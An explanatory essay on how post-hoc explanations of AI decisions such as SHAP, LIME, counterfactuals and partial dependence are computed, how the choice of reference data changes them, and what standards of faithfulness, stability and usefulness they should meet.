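# Standards for explanations of AI decisions and how manipulated data can defeat them

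## What an explanation of an AI decision is computed from

In the technical sense, an explanation of an AI decision is the output of a second computation that someone runs on a model to account for a result. The model might score loan applications, classify medical scans or estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Few such models are simple enough to understand by reading them. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a deliberately small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student, and even that network had 941 weights.

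One way to make AI decisions explainable is to build only models simple enough for people to read. The other is to use a separate method to compute an explanation after the decision, without changing the model. This is called a *post-hoc explanation*. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that much of the appeal of post-hoc methods is that they put no limit on the model's complexity and let its owner keep it secret. Four common forms are the attribution, the counterfactual, the partial dependence curve and the heat map. Language models also write prose explanations of their answers, which are further output from the same model.

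A toy lender will serve for all four. Its model takes an applicant's annual income and existing debt, both in thousands of pounds, and the years spent in the current job:

score = income − 2 × debt + 3 × years

The lender approves anyone who scores 20 or more. One applicant earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and has been in the job for two years. The score is 30 − 24 + 6 = 12, so the lender refuses the application. This model is too simple to need an explanation, but the reader can check every figure below by hand, which is impossible for a real credit model with dozens or hundreds of features.

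### Attribution: SHAP and LIME

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. The best-known family of attribution methods is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the rule with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come in. An employee's due is the amount by which profit rises when that employee joins, averaged over all the groups of colleagues the employee might be joining. For a model, the features are the employees and the prediction is the profit. With F for the set of all d features, and v(S) for the prediction when only the features in the group S are known, the share of feature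 j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ], summed over every group S ⊆ F that leaves out j.

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j in a random ordering of all the features. For example, a different model might output 1 for an applicant with both a high income and a long job record, and 0 for everyone else. If income comes first, it adds nothing, and the job record then adds 1. In the reverse order, income adds 1. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so each feature gets a half.

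The awkward part is v(S). A model needs a number in every slot, so whoever runs the method must decide what stands in for an absent feature. Chen and colleagues distinguish three main answers:

- *Baseline*: a single fixed value replaces the absent feature. The choice can be quite arbitrary. In one of their illustrations, with zero as the baseline, being male has a share of 0 or of −10 depending only on whether the data code men as 0 or as 1.
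- *Marginal*: the method fills the gap with values from many rows of a dataset and averages the predictions.
- *Conditional*: the method does the same, but uses only values that are plausible given the features already known.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average. Because that average is hard to estimate, they then proposed treating the features as independent, which leads to the marginal version. The two versions can differ on whether a feature matters at all. Chen and colleagues report a mortality model that did not use body mass index as an input. Its marginal Shapley values would have been zero, but conditional values gave it high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

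For a linear model and a fixed set of rows, the marginal version collapses into something very short. A known feature contributes its weight times the applicant's value, and an absent one contributes its weight times the average value in the rows. Adding feature j therefore changes the prediction by the same amount whichever group it joins, and the average of identical numbers is that number:

φⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − mⱼ)

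Here wⱼ is the weight, xⱼ the applicant's value and mⱼ the mean of feature j in the reference rows. Suppose those rows average £40,000 of income, £10,000 of debt and four years in the job, for an average score of 32. The refused applicant's shares are then

- income: 1 × (30 − 40) = −10
- debt: −2 × (12 − 10) = −4
- years: 3 × (2 − 4) = −6

They add up to −20, exactly the distance from the average score of 32 down to the applicant's 12. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. (Their own formula for linear models gives the starting point as the model's constant term, which is 0 here and would leave the total at −20. The sum works only from the average prediction.)

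Outside such easy cases, the amount of calculation grows fast with the number of features. Thirty features form more than a billion groups, so general-purpose SHAP software evaluates a random sample of them, and two runs can give slightly different results. Linear models and decision trees have shortcuts that give exact results.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reaches an attribution by another route. The method generates many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, weights each copy by its closeness to the original, and fits a small linear model g to the results. Formally it picks the g that minimises

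Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

where z runs over the copies and π(z) = exp(−distance² / σ²) shrinks as a copy moves away from the input. The coefficients of g are the explanation. Someone has to choose the distance, the width σ, the number of copies and the number of features that g may use. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the result fairly robust to the luck of the draw, because distant copies carry little weight. A later paper, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

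If LIME works directly on the toy lender's three numbers and may keep all of them, it recovers the weights 1, −2 and 3. Job tenure now has the largest number, whereas SHAP put income first. Both outputs are correct, because LIME's figures are rates of change, per thousand pounds or per year, while SHAP's are differences from an average person. Lundberg and Lee showed that the two methods fit the same additive form, and that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if the copies are weighted in one particular way, which differs from LIME's original weighting.

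### Counterfactual: the cheapest change that crosses the line

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of which changes to the input would have changed the decision. In the standard example from Wachter and colleagues, an income of £30,000 brings a refusal where £45,000 would have brought a loan. Since many changes would do, the usual aim is the smallest. Wachter and colleagues look for a new input x′ that minimises

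λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures how far x′ lies from the person's actual data x. They raise λ step by step until the output comes close enough to the target. Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, use the same two ingredients, a penalty for missing the desired outcome and a cost θ for the change. When the change turns an unfavourable decision into a favourable one, θ is the *cost of recourse*. Geometrically, a model that approves or refuses divides the space of possible applicants along a decision boundary, and the counterfactual is the cheapest step across it.

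The refused applicant is 8 points short and could close the gap with £8,000 more income, £4,000 less debt, or another two years and eight months in the job. The smallest of these changes depends on how one compares pounds with years. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of people's values from the median in some dataset. If that figure is £8,000 for income, £2,000 for debt and two years for tenure, the three changes have sizes 1, 2 and about 1.3, and the explanation is "earn £38,000". In a dataset where incomes vary half as much, the income change has size 2, and the explanation becomes "stay in the job another two years and eight months".

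Their experiment with the law students shows how much an explanation depends on the way distance is measured. They asked what would bring a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3 up to an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have, and an exam score of 20.6. After they scaled the changes by the median absolute deviation, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. They also had to restrict the race column to its two codes, because the first search had returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4.

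### Partial dependence: the average over everyone

Attributions and counterfactuals are *local* explanations, each about one decision. Partial dependence is *global*. It is the model's average prediction as one feature takes different values across a dataset, and people usually draw it as a curve. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, give the standard estimator, which in slightly simpler notation is

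PDⱼ(z) = (1/N) × Σ f(row i with feature j set to z), summed over the N rows of the dataset.

The curve for income comes from setting everyone's income to £20,000, averaging the scores, then repeating with £21,000 and so on. For the earlier reference rows, the curve is a straight line, z − 20 + 12 = z − 8, which reaches the approval bar at an income of £28,000. The applicant earned £30,000 and was still refused. The curve describes people with average debt and average tenure, whereas this applicant's own line, z − 18, reaches the bar only at £38,000.

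Overwriting a column also creates records of people who do not exist. If income and debt rise together in the data, the average will include low earners with a rich household's mortgage. The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* warns that the method does not account for correlations between the chosen feature and the others.

### Heat map: the pixels that matter

Suppose the lender also wants a photograph of the house that secures the loan, and a neural network scores the building's condition. A list of shares for a million pixels would be useless, so the explanation is a picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score changes as that pixel changes slightly. For each pixel, they keep the largest absolute value across the colour channels and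 plot these values as a map of the image. A bright patch over a cracked wall would mean that small changes there strongly affect the score.

The justification starts from a linear model, where the size of a weight shows how important its pixel is. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that function are the network's derivatives with respect to the pixels. On the toy credit model, the same method gives 1, 2 and 3 for every applicant. Computing a map takes one backward pass through the network, but still involves choices. For example, Simonyan and colleagues averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

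### Where the data come in

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, treat an explanation as a function with two arguments, the model and the data. For the questions that follow it helps to separate four:

E(f, x, D, s)

f is the model, x the input whose result needs explaining, D the *reference data* (also called background data) that the method averages over or compares with, and s the settings, including any random seed. The methods differ in how they use them.

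| Explanation | Role of x | Role of D | Typical settings s |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | the values that get the shares | supplies stand-ins for absent features | treatment of absent features, number of sampled groups, seed |
| LIME | centre of the neighbourhood | none in the original formulation | distance, width σ, number of copies, number of features, seed |
| Counterfactual | starting point of the change | sets the scale of each feature; in some methods supplies the answer | distance, weight λ, starting values of the search |
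| Partial dependence | none | the rows in the average | feature, values of z |
| Heat map | the image | none | output to explain, handling of colours, crops |

The entry about supplying the answer refers to a simple method that Artelt and colleagues describe. It searches a dataset, often the training set, for the nearest person with the desired outcome and presents that person's data as the counterfactual.

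A learning procedure A produced the model f from *training data* T, the examples from which it was learned, so the full expression is E(A(T), x, D, s). An explanation can therefore depend on the training examples, the input and the reference rows. The training examples and the reference rows often come from the same file. Chen and colleagues note that the reference set can be the whole training set, but in practice is often a moderate number of rows from the training or test data.

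The two roles are still different. If a few more training examples had led the learning procedure to set the approval bar at 23 instead of 20, the applicant would still be refused but would need an income of £41,000 instead of £38,000 to be approved, which raises the cost of recourse by £3,000. The SHAP shares would stay the same because they describe the score, which has not changed. If the model is instead left alone and the reference rows are replaced with a group that averages £30,000 of income, £6,000 of debt and five years in the job, every applicant gets the same decision as before. But this applicant's shares change from −10, −4 and −6 to 0, −12 and −9, so income, previously the main reason for the refusal, drops out of the explanation.

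Both sets of shares are calculated correctly. Chen and colleagues use medical data to illustrate that comparing an older man with other older men answers a different question from comparing him with everybody. An explanation that leaves out its reference group is therefore incomplete, even if its numbers are exact. Baniecki and colleagues go further and treat partial dependence as a function of the entire dataset, so with 1,000 rows of 20 variables, the curve may depend on 20,000 numbers.

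### Provider, recipient, auditor

The *provider* produces the explanation, and the *recipient* gets it. In the loan case these are the lender and the applicant. An *auditor* is an outsider who checks the explanation or the model behind it, perhaps on the applicant's behalf. The provider normally has all the arguments of E and chooses D and s. The applicant knows x, the decision and whatever the provider sends. An auditor's access falls somewhere between the two. At the low end of the range Bordt and colleagues describe, an auditor may only submit made-up applicants and collect the decisions and explanations. At the high end, the auditor also receives the source code and the training data.

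How much this imbalance matters depends on what the explanation is for. Wachter and colleagues had in mind an applicant who may want to understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change before applying again. Bordt and colleagues call such a setting adversarial because the lender and applicant want different things, and the lender has some reason to prefer an explanation that gives no grounds for complaint. Researchers have shown that providers and others can manipulate explanations deliberately. An audit for discrimination is adversarial in the same way, and the law-student network is a small example of how an explanation can help with one. For the black students in the sample, the counterfactuals included a change of race to white, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence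 that race played no part.

Debugging is the cooperative case, since provider and recipient are the same team or at least want the same thing. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that labelled newsgroup messages as Christian or atheist with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", a problem the accuracy figure didn't reveal. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheist class.

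Scientists also use explanations to look for patterns in nature that a model has learned, and they can easily mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the world. Bordt and colleagues imagine a disease caused by smoking and a model whose data record age and blood pressure but not smoking. An explanation of the model's diagnoses might well point to age. That could be an accurate description of the model, but a doctor who concluded that age causes the disease would be wrong.

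## Why explanations should be held to a standard

The toy lender can change the reference group and correctly tell the refused applicant either that a low income took 10 points off the score or that income made no difference. Both explanations are arithmetically correct, so arithmetic alone cannot determine which one the applicant should get.

A description of a method states what it outputs for a given model, input and dataset, but judging whether that output is good enough requires a standard, which states what an explanation ought to achieve. It is easy to mistake the description for a standard because every method outputs something, and the output usually has a reassuring name such as "feature importance". In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) complain that much research picks a technical definition of importance, such as the steepest gradient or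 the largest Shapley value, and builds algorithms to compute it without considering what makes an explanation good.

### Which question should the explanation answer?

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019) offers a normative framework that starts with the person receiving the explanation. Zednik adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, by which a system is opaque to anyone who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain what the system does. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, and the facts that make a system transparent to a programmer may be useless to a loan applicant.

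To work out who needs what, he borrows from David Marr, whose 1982 book on vision distinguished three levels at which scientists can explain an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system does and why, the algorithmic level how it does it, and the implementational level where in the hardware (or the brain) this happens. Zednik matches the four questions to the people around a system that assesses loan applications:

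| Question | A good answer gives | Who mainly asks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | the mapping from inputs to outputs | staff who enter the data | which fields go in, and that a risk score of 0.794 comes out |
| Why does it do that? | the pattern in the world that the mapping follows | applicants, examiners, people whose data trained the model, staff who act on the score | whether a foreign place of birth raised the score |
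| How does it do it? | the steps in between | developers | which categories of applicant the model has learned |
| Where does it happen? | the physical parts | hardware engineers, sometimes others | which country's servers hold the data |

The difference between "what" and "why" is the least obvious. Zednik illustrates it with a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. It classified the pictures correctly, which answers the what-question. But all the friendly tanks appeared in sunshine and all the enemy ones under cloud, and the network had learned to recognise the weather, which a heat map would probably have shown by highlighting the sky.

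We can know what a network outputs without knowing how it computed it. A network that evaluates 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) might work out the inner brackets first, or it might go from left to right and flip the signs as needed. Both routes give a final answer of −1, but after reading the 3, a brackets-first network should hold the value −1 and a left-to-right network should hold 6. Zednik describes an experiment in which Hupkes and colleagues trained secondary networks to read such intermediate values from the original networks, and found a better fit with the left-to-right route.

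In this framework, an explanation that answers the wrong question is bad even if it is true. A full list of the model's weights, for example, is useless to an applicant. But the framework gives no basis for choosing between two answers to the same why-question, such as "your income lowered your score by 10 points" and "your income made no difference."

### True explanations and acceptable reasons

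Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, objects that Zednik's framework covers only epistemic demands, meaning what each party needs to know. AI systems also contain social and ethical judgements, which people need to be able to assess. In her example, a hiring model represents candidates by age, education, gender and time in their previous job, and it rejects Nora, a competent candidate, because she is female. Kasirzadeh argues that this explanation could be true and Nora could understand it, but it would still not be a good explanation, because the model should not have used gender.

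This seems to confuse the quality of an explanation with the quality of the reason it reports. An explanation that says Nora was rejected for being female is very good, even though the reason is bad, because it gives her what she would need for a discrimination complaint. A standard that marked explanations down for citing unacceptable reasons would reward employers for hiding them. It makes more sense to judge the explanation by whether it reports the model's reasons, and then to judge the reasons.

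Kasirzadeh's wider point still holds. Most methods connect Nora's features to the output but leave out why the model has those features, whose records it learned from and what the developers set it to predict. Kasirzadeh counts facts about the design as explanations too. One of her cases is a healthcare allocation system that used predicted costs to measure the benefit of care, with harmful results for Black patients. A SHAP attribution could describe such a model perfectly without revealing the problem, which lay in the choice of what to predict. She would also include ethicists, social scientists and policymakers among the people whose questions count.

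### A right to explanation

Neither framework shows that anyone is owed an explanation. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people are owed one. She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit must protect an important, widely shared interest that is under threat, and must do so better than the alternatives and without imposing too great a burden.

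The interest here is what she calls *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them under an institution's rules. People exercise it when they work out how to qualify for a loan next year, get a mistake corrected, or have a say in the rules themselves. It matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. One of her examples is IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers the city fired could not find anyone to explain why.

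Vredenburgh argues that people need to know the rule behind a decision and the reasons for it, because evidence of wrongdoing, though easier to supply, may not be enough on its own. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs that he was qualified to do, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on the personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father and would probably not have known what the same evidence showed.

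The explanations Vredenburgh has in mind are quite different from SHAP's. A *normative* explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it, while a *causal* one describes what generally causes the outcome that the rule rewards. The toy lender's −6 for years in the job is neither, because it doesn't show why job tenure should matter to a lender or whether staying in a job makes anyone more likely to repay. Vredenburgh also distinguishes her proposal from the kind of counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed, which link a model's inputs to its outputs. A perfect standard for post-hoc explanations would therefore satisfy only part of the right she defends.

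Cost is the hardest part of her argument. Simple explanations may be too crude to act on, while detailed personal ones may cost decision-makers too much. She proposes requiring a general description of the rules and providing free experts to help people use it. When Indiana automated welfare eligibility in a pilot programme, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker they could phone to find out which form or signature was missing.

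A general description of an algorithm can be enough to expose an error. An Australian government algorithm looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of seasonal work and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing the details of their own case.

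### Does explaining a model have moral value?

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue against such a right in most cases, on the grounds that the explanation would be superfluous, impossible to obtain, or a worse way to achieve the same benefit than some alternative. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision about an individual, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people who want to challenge a decision need a justifiable algorithm, and that pursuing transparency for this purpose would be a mistake.

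The most direct defence of explainable AI against this scepticism concerns the person who makes a decision as much as the person it affects. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (Brand and Nannini, 2023) starts from the idea that moral duties hold between beings who can exchange reasons and could in principle swap places, as a bank employee and a loan applicant could. A machine cannot take part in this. An employee who approves a recommendation only because "the AI said so" acts as an instrument of the system and has no reasons to share with the applicant. An explanation lets the employee consider the system's reasons and adopt or reject them. Brand and Nannini therefore argue that explanations have moral value only as a means, and that this value depends on how truthfully they represent the decision process. An employee who adopts a false account of the model has still not considered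 the actual grounds of the decision.

Explanations should be held to a standard even while this dispute continues, because lenders and employers already send them and people act on them. Karlan and Kugelberg allow an exception for explanations that expose an unjustified decision, but even these must be accurate to be useful. Applicants also cannot know beforehand whether theirs is one of these rare cases.

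### The argument for a common standard

The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People use explanations as evidence about decisions.
2. The provider chooses the method, the data and the settings.
3. The provider's interests can conflict with the recipient's.
4. The provider can defend several incompatible explanations of the same decision.
5. Therefore someone other than the provider should fix the criterion for a good explanation.

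Martens and colleagues list five purposes of explanations: winning acceptance for a system, justifying individual decisions, revealing faulty reasoning, improving the model, and helping people learn over the long term. The idea that explanations are evidence fits best when someone wants to justify a decision or find a fault in it. A company that explains its system to win acceptance may not be offering evidence, though its customers will probably treat the explanation as evidence.

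People can also treat an explanation as evidence of something it does not show. In a hypothetical case from Martens and colleagues, a judge rejects a plea agreement because the explanation lists the defendant's unstable employment, lack of community support and criminal record as the most important features, even though the model predicted a low risk of reoffending. Martens and colleagues also point out that "why did the system deny me credit?" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy?". Explanations should therefore be held to a standard, but that standard would have to make clear what an explanation is evidence of.

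The provider makes the choices behind an explanation because it has access that the recipient lacks, but access can change. A regulator could prescribe the reference data, and an auditor with access to the model could compute a second explanation. An ordinary applicant still lacks this access, and Martens and colleagues note that recipients currently have to check the quality of explanations themselves.

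The premise is only that interests *can* conflict, so it is easy to defend. Suppose a self-driving car crashes and its manufacturer releases explanations that attribute the crash to road conditions and human error but omit the car's delayed braking. Martens and colleagues give this example and observe that such explanations can still be correct. Interests can also conflict without dishonesty. If a card company tells customers exactly why it flagged a payment, fraudsters also learn what to avoid.

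Recipients also have a stake in which explanation they get. A loan applicant might prefer whichever explanation shows how to satisfy the formula without becoming more likely to repay. Letting recipients choose the criterion would therefore replace one interested party with another.

The premise that a decision can have several defensible explanations needs the most revision. The refused applicant's three counterfactuals, about income, debt and time in the job, are all true, so they cannot contradict each other. The two SHAP results don't contradict each other either, once the reference group for each is stated. Kasirzadeh regards different kinds of explanation as complementary, and Martens and colleagues accept that several can be reasonable.

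Several explanations can be true of the same decision and still lead the recipient to different conclusions, and the argument for a standard requires only this. One explanation leads a loan applicant to look for better pay and another to pay off debts, and an applicant who receives only one may not realise that there was a choice. Choosing which explanation to give can also hide wrongdoing. Suppose the lender adds 8 points for men, and the applicant is a woman with a score of 12. "You would have been approved with £8,000 more income" and "you would have been approved if you were a man" are both true, but the lender has an obvious reason to send the first. Bordt and colleagues make this freedom to choose central to their case against post-hoc explanations in adversarial settings.

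Even with the repair, the conclusion does not follow automatically. The provider could publicly commit to one method and one reference group before seeing any applications. This would stop it from tailoring explanations to individual applicants, but it could still make one convenient choice for everybody, such as comparing applicants only with people on similar incomes so that income never looks like the problem. The provider could instead disclose every choice and leave the judgement to the recipient, but this would help an auditor far more than an applicant.

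The premises support the view that the provider should not be the only judge of whether its explanation is good enough. An outsider could write the criterion in advance or check the provider's choice against a stated purpose. Martens and colleagues favour putting the burden of proof on developers, who would have to disclose the risks of their explanations to regulators beforehand. Similarly, companies can value the goods in a warehouse in more than one defensible way, but accounting rules limit the choice and make them state which method they used.

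### Objections

Martens and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt that a common standard is possible. They define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, meaning how the recipient already understands the matter. They call the problem ill-defined because this fit varies with the person, the goal and the circumstances. A developer may want detail that would overwhelm an applicant, and the simple version that suits the applicant may not satisfy a regulator.

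This means no single format will suit everyone, but explanations can still share some requirements because some defects do not depend on the recipient. The same paper lists seven ways explanations go wrong. Its first example, an explanation that cites employment stability when the model does not use it, is wrong whoever reads it. By contrast, whether a list of 100 SHAP values is incoherent or unnecessary depends on who receives it. In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) distinguishes four types of explanation with different criteria for each, and notes that one can assess whether an explanation is accurate separately from whether it produces understanding. Judging an explanation only by whether it fits the recipient's mental model would also be dangerous. Martens and colleagues warn of a doctor who follows flawed AI advice because the explanation agrees with what the doctor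 already believes.

More troublingly, a premature standard could give official approval to methods that don't work. Providers could point to a certificate while recipients remained as badly informed as before. Yao calls it a pyrrhic victory if the law enforces explanations but people judge them by inappropriate criteria, and Martens and colleagues fear an illusion of accountability. This objection is strong against a standard that approves a particular method, such as SHAP, but weaker against one that sets tests a method can fail, usually measures of faithfulness and stability. Such a standard must also allow for the possibility that no available explanation is good enough. Vredenburgh accepts this consequence. Where the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or distributes entitlements, the right she defends rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how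 to comply. Regulators might still adopt weak tests because strong ones don't yet exist.

One objection to holding machines to a stricter rule is that human decision-makers are opaque too. Karlan and Kugelberg argue that defenders of a right to explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable areas of policy, without good grounds. Vredenburgh's argument avoids this objection because it covers any hierarchical institution that people cannot avoid, whether or not it uses computers. Her opening example is Kafka's *The Trial*.

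Society judges human decisions by outside criteria, partly because people's motives are hard to see. If an employer selects members of a protected group at 80% or less of the rate of the group with the highest rate, US regulators treat that as a sign of discrimination. An employer that hires half of the men who apply and 35% of the women has a ratio of 70% and may have to justify its procedure. Nobody can make a manager reconsider an application with one fact changed and no memory of the first decision, but anyone with access to a model can run that test thousands of times. This is a reason to hold explanations of a model's decisions to a higher standard than explanations of human decisions, at least where they are easy to check.

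The last objection is that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly, instead of opaque models with post-hoc explanations, which would make much of this discussion unnecessary. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in 2019. If an explanation matched the opaque model everywhere, it could replace the model. Otherwise, it is wrong in places, and the recipient may not know which. An article in Tech Policy Press applies a similar argument to the law, concluding that post-hoc explanations are too unreliable for identifying or overturning unfair decisions, so a right to explanation is feasible only with interpretable models.

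Rudin's dilemma is strongest against methods such as LIME that replace the model with a simpler one. A counterfactual does not approximate the model, so a statement such as "With an income of £38,000 you would have been approved" can be exactly true of a network with a billion weights, and someone with access can verify it by running the network once. But a counterfactual leaves out so much that the provider can select what to reveal.

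An interpretable model does not remove that room by itself. The toy lender's formula is as readable as a model can be, and it still produced rival explanations. Its simplicity would help the applicant only if the lender published the formula, because the applicant could then check any explanation against it or ignore the explanations altogether.

How widely Rudin's proposal can be applied depends on how much accuracy a readable model loses. She argues that it need not lose any, especially on data with meaningful columns such as income and debt, while Tech Policy Press takes the common view that more complex models tend to be more accurate. Where a readable model performs as well, lenders have little reason to use an opaque one for a decision about someone's livelihood. The photograph of the house is a harder case, because a short formula probably can't determine the state of the walls from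 a million pixels. The lender would have to send a surveyor or find some other way to account for the network's score.

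## What makes an explanation good: faithfulness, stability and usefulness

A standard for explanations has to name the qualities it tests, and researchers have proposed a great many. Speith, in *A Review of Taxonomies of XAI Evaluation Methods*, counted nearly 250 across 160 publications (XAI is short for explainable AI). Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, sorted the tests from 362 publications into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use. Six requirements matter most to someone who relies on an explanation of a decision:

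| Requirement | An explanation meets it if | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | what it states about the model is true | agreement between the model's outputs and those the explanation implies |
| Completeness | it leaves out nothing that affected the result | how much of the model's behaviour it accounts for |
| Stability | it stays the same under changes that should not matter | average distance between the explanations before and after such a change |
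| Sensitivity | it changes when the model's behaviour changes | distance between the explanations of a trained model and a scrambled one |
| Comprehensibility | its recipient can understand it | whether the recipient can work out what it implies for a new case |
| Usefulness for action | the recipient can follow it and get the promised result | the share of recipients who succeed |

An explanation can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Suppose the toy lender told every refused applicant, "Your income was too low." This explanation would be perfectly stable and easy to understand, but it would be false for someone with a high income and large debts, and it would stay the same even if the lender switched to a model that ignored income.

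### Faithfulness and completeness

Checking whether a counterfactual is faithful takes a single run of the model. An attribution is harder to check because someone must first decide how to derive a prediction from its list of shares.

If the explanation is a small model g, as in LIME, an auditor can run it alongside the original model f. Faithfulness is then the probability that g(x) = f(x) for an input drawn from some population. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) cites a comparison in which the best method came close to 85% agreement and LIME often did worse. But even full agreement would not show that both models base their decisions on the same factors. If income and job tenure always rise together among the lender's applicants, a model that uses only income can agree every time with one that uses only tenure.

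In a removal test, the auditor replaces an important feature with a neutral value and measures how much the model's output or accuracy changes. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most common way to measure faithfulness in practice. The toy lender's shares pass this test, because raising the applicant's income to the reference average of £40,000 adds 10 points, as income's share of −10 implies.

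A more direct test is whether someone who has only the explanation can predict the model's output. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) tried this on a model that scores patches of tissue for the risk from colorectal cancer. Their explanation, based on earlier analyses, was that disorganised tumour tissue and tumour cells that invade fat raise the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. They gave this explanation to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, with descriptions of 132 patches, and asked it to predict the cancer model's scores. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o achieved 0.62 with this explanation and 0.55 with a nonsense one about cows and camels. On the 29 patches with the most extreme scores, the figures were 0.79 and 0.60.

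The test has limits, because a poor result could mean that GPT-4o misread the tissue. The test also barely distinguished the detailed explanation from a crude one about tumour cells and immune cells, which scored 0.77 on the extreme patches. Checking individual claims by hand was more revealing. When Schirris and colleagues moved the patch to include healthy glands, the risk score rose, although the explanation implied that it should fall.

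An explanation can also be true but leave out most of what happened, as "your debt took 4 points off your score" does. The German research centre DFKI treats correctness and completeness as two parts of fidelity, another word for faithfulness. "Complete" has two other technical meanings. An attribution is complete if its shares add up correctly, a requirement also called local accuracy. A ranking of features is complete if it puts every pair in order. The toy lender's shares of −10, −4 and −6 are complete in both technical senses, but they leave out the approval bar, so the applicant can't tell from them why a score of 12 was too low.

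### Stability and sensitivity

To measure stability, someone has to decide which changes should not matter and how to measure the distance between two explanations. The *drift* Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after such changes. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, turn it into an index:

reliability = 1 / (1 + Δ)

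No drift gives 1, and a drift of 1 gives 0.5. In February 2026 they proposed four axioms that a reliable explanation should satisfy:

- *Small perturbations*: if the input changes by a small amount δ, the explanation changes by at most C × |δ|, for some constant C.
- *Redundant features*: if one feature is nearly a copy of another, such as height in inches and in centimetres, merging them does not change the explanation.
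- *Model updates*: if retraining hardly changes the model's behaviour, it hardly changes the explanation.
- *Population shifts*: if the population changes slightly, the average explanation changes at most in proportion.

The first axiom rules out sudden jumps, but it still allows explanations to change very fast because C can be any number. The formal version of the third axiom only requires reliability to approach 1 as drift approaches 0, so it restricts the index rather than the explanation.

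The second depends on what merging means. If the toy lender entered income twice, each time with half the weight, SHAP would split the share of −10 into −5 and −5. Sengupta and colleagues drop the duplicate's share and compare the remaining −5 with the −10 that a single income feature would get. SHAP fails this test, but it would pass if they added the two shares.

Sengupta and colleagues tested the axioms on models of brain recordings, human activity and Norwegian electricity demand. Under small random noise, SHAP had drifts of 0.95, 0.76 and 0.98, or reliabilities of 0.51, 0.57 and 0.51. Random numbers used in place of explanations had drifts between 6 and 33. *Integrated Gradients*, which adds up a model's derivatives along a straight path from a baseline to the input, had a reliability of about 0.50 on all three models but 0.99 on an image classifier. They conclude that popular methods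 have widespread reliability failures, especially when features are redundant.

The exact figures deserve some caution. If drift is measured as an ordinary distance, a reliability of 0.5 has no fixed meaning, because reporting the same shares in tenths of a point would multiply the drift by ten. The reported drift of −0.29 for SHAP after retraining is impossible, because an average distance cannot be negative.

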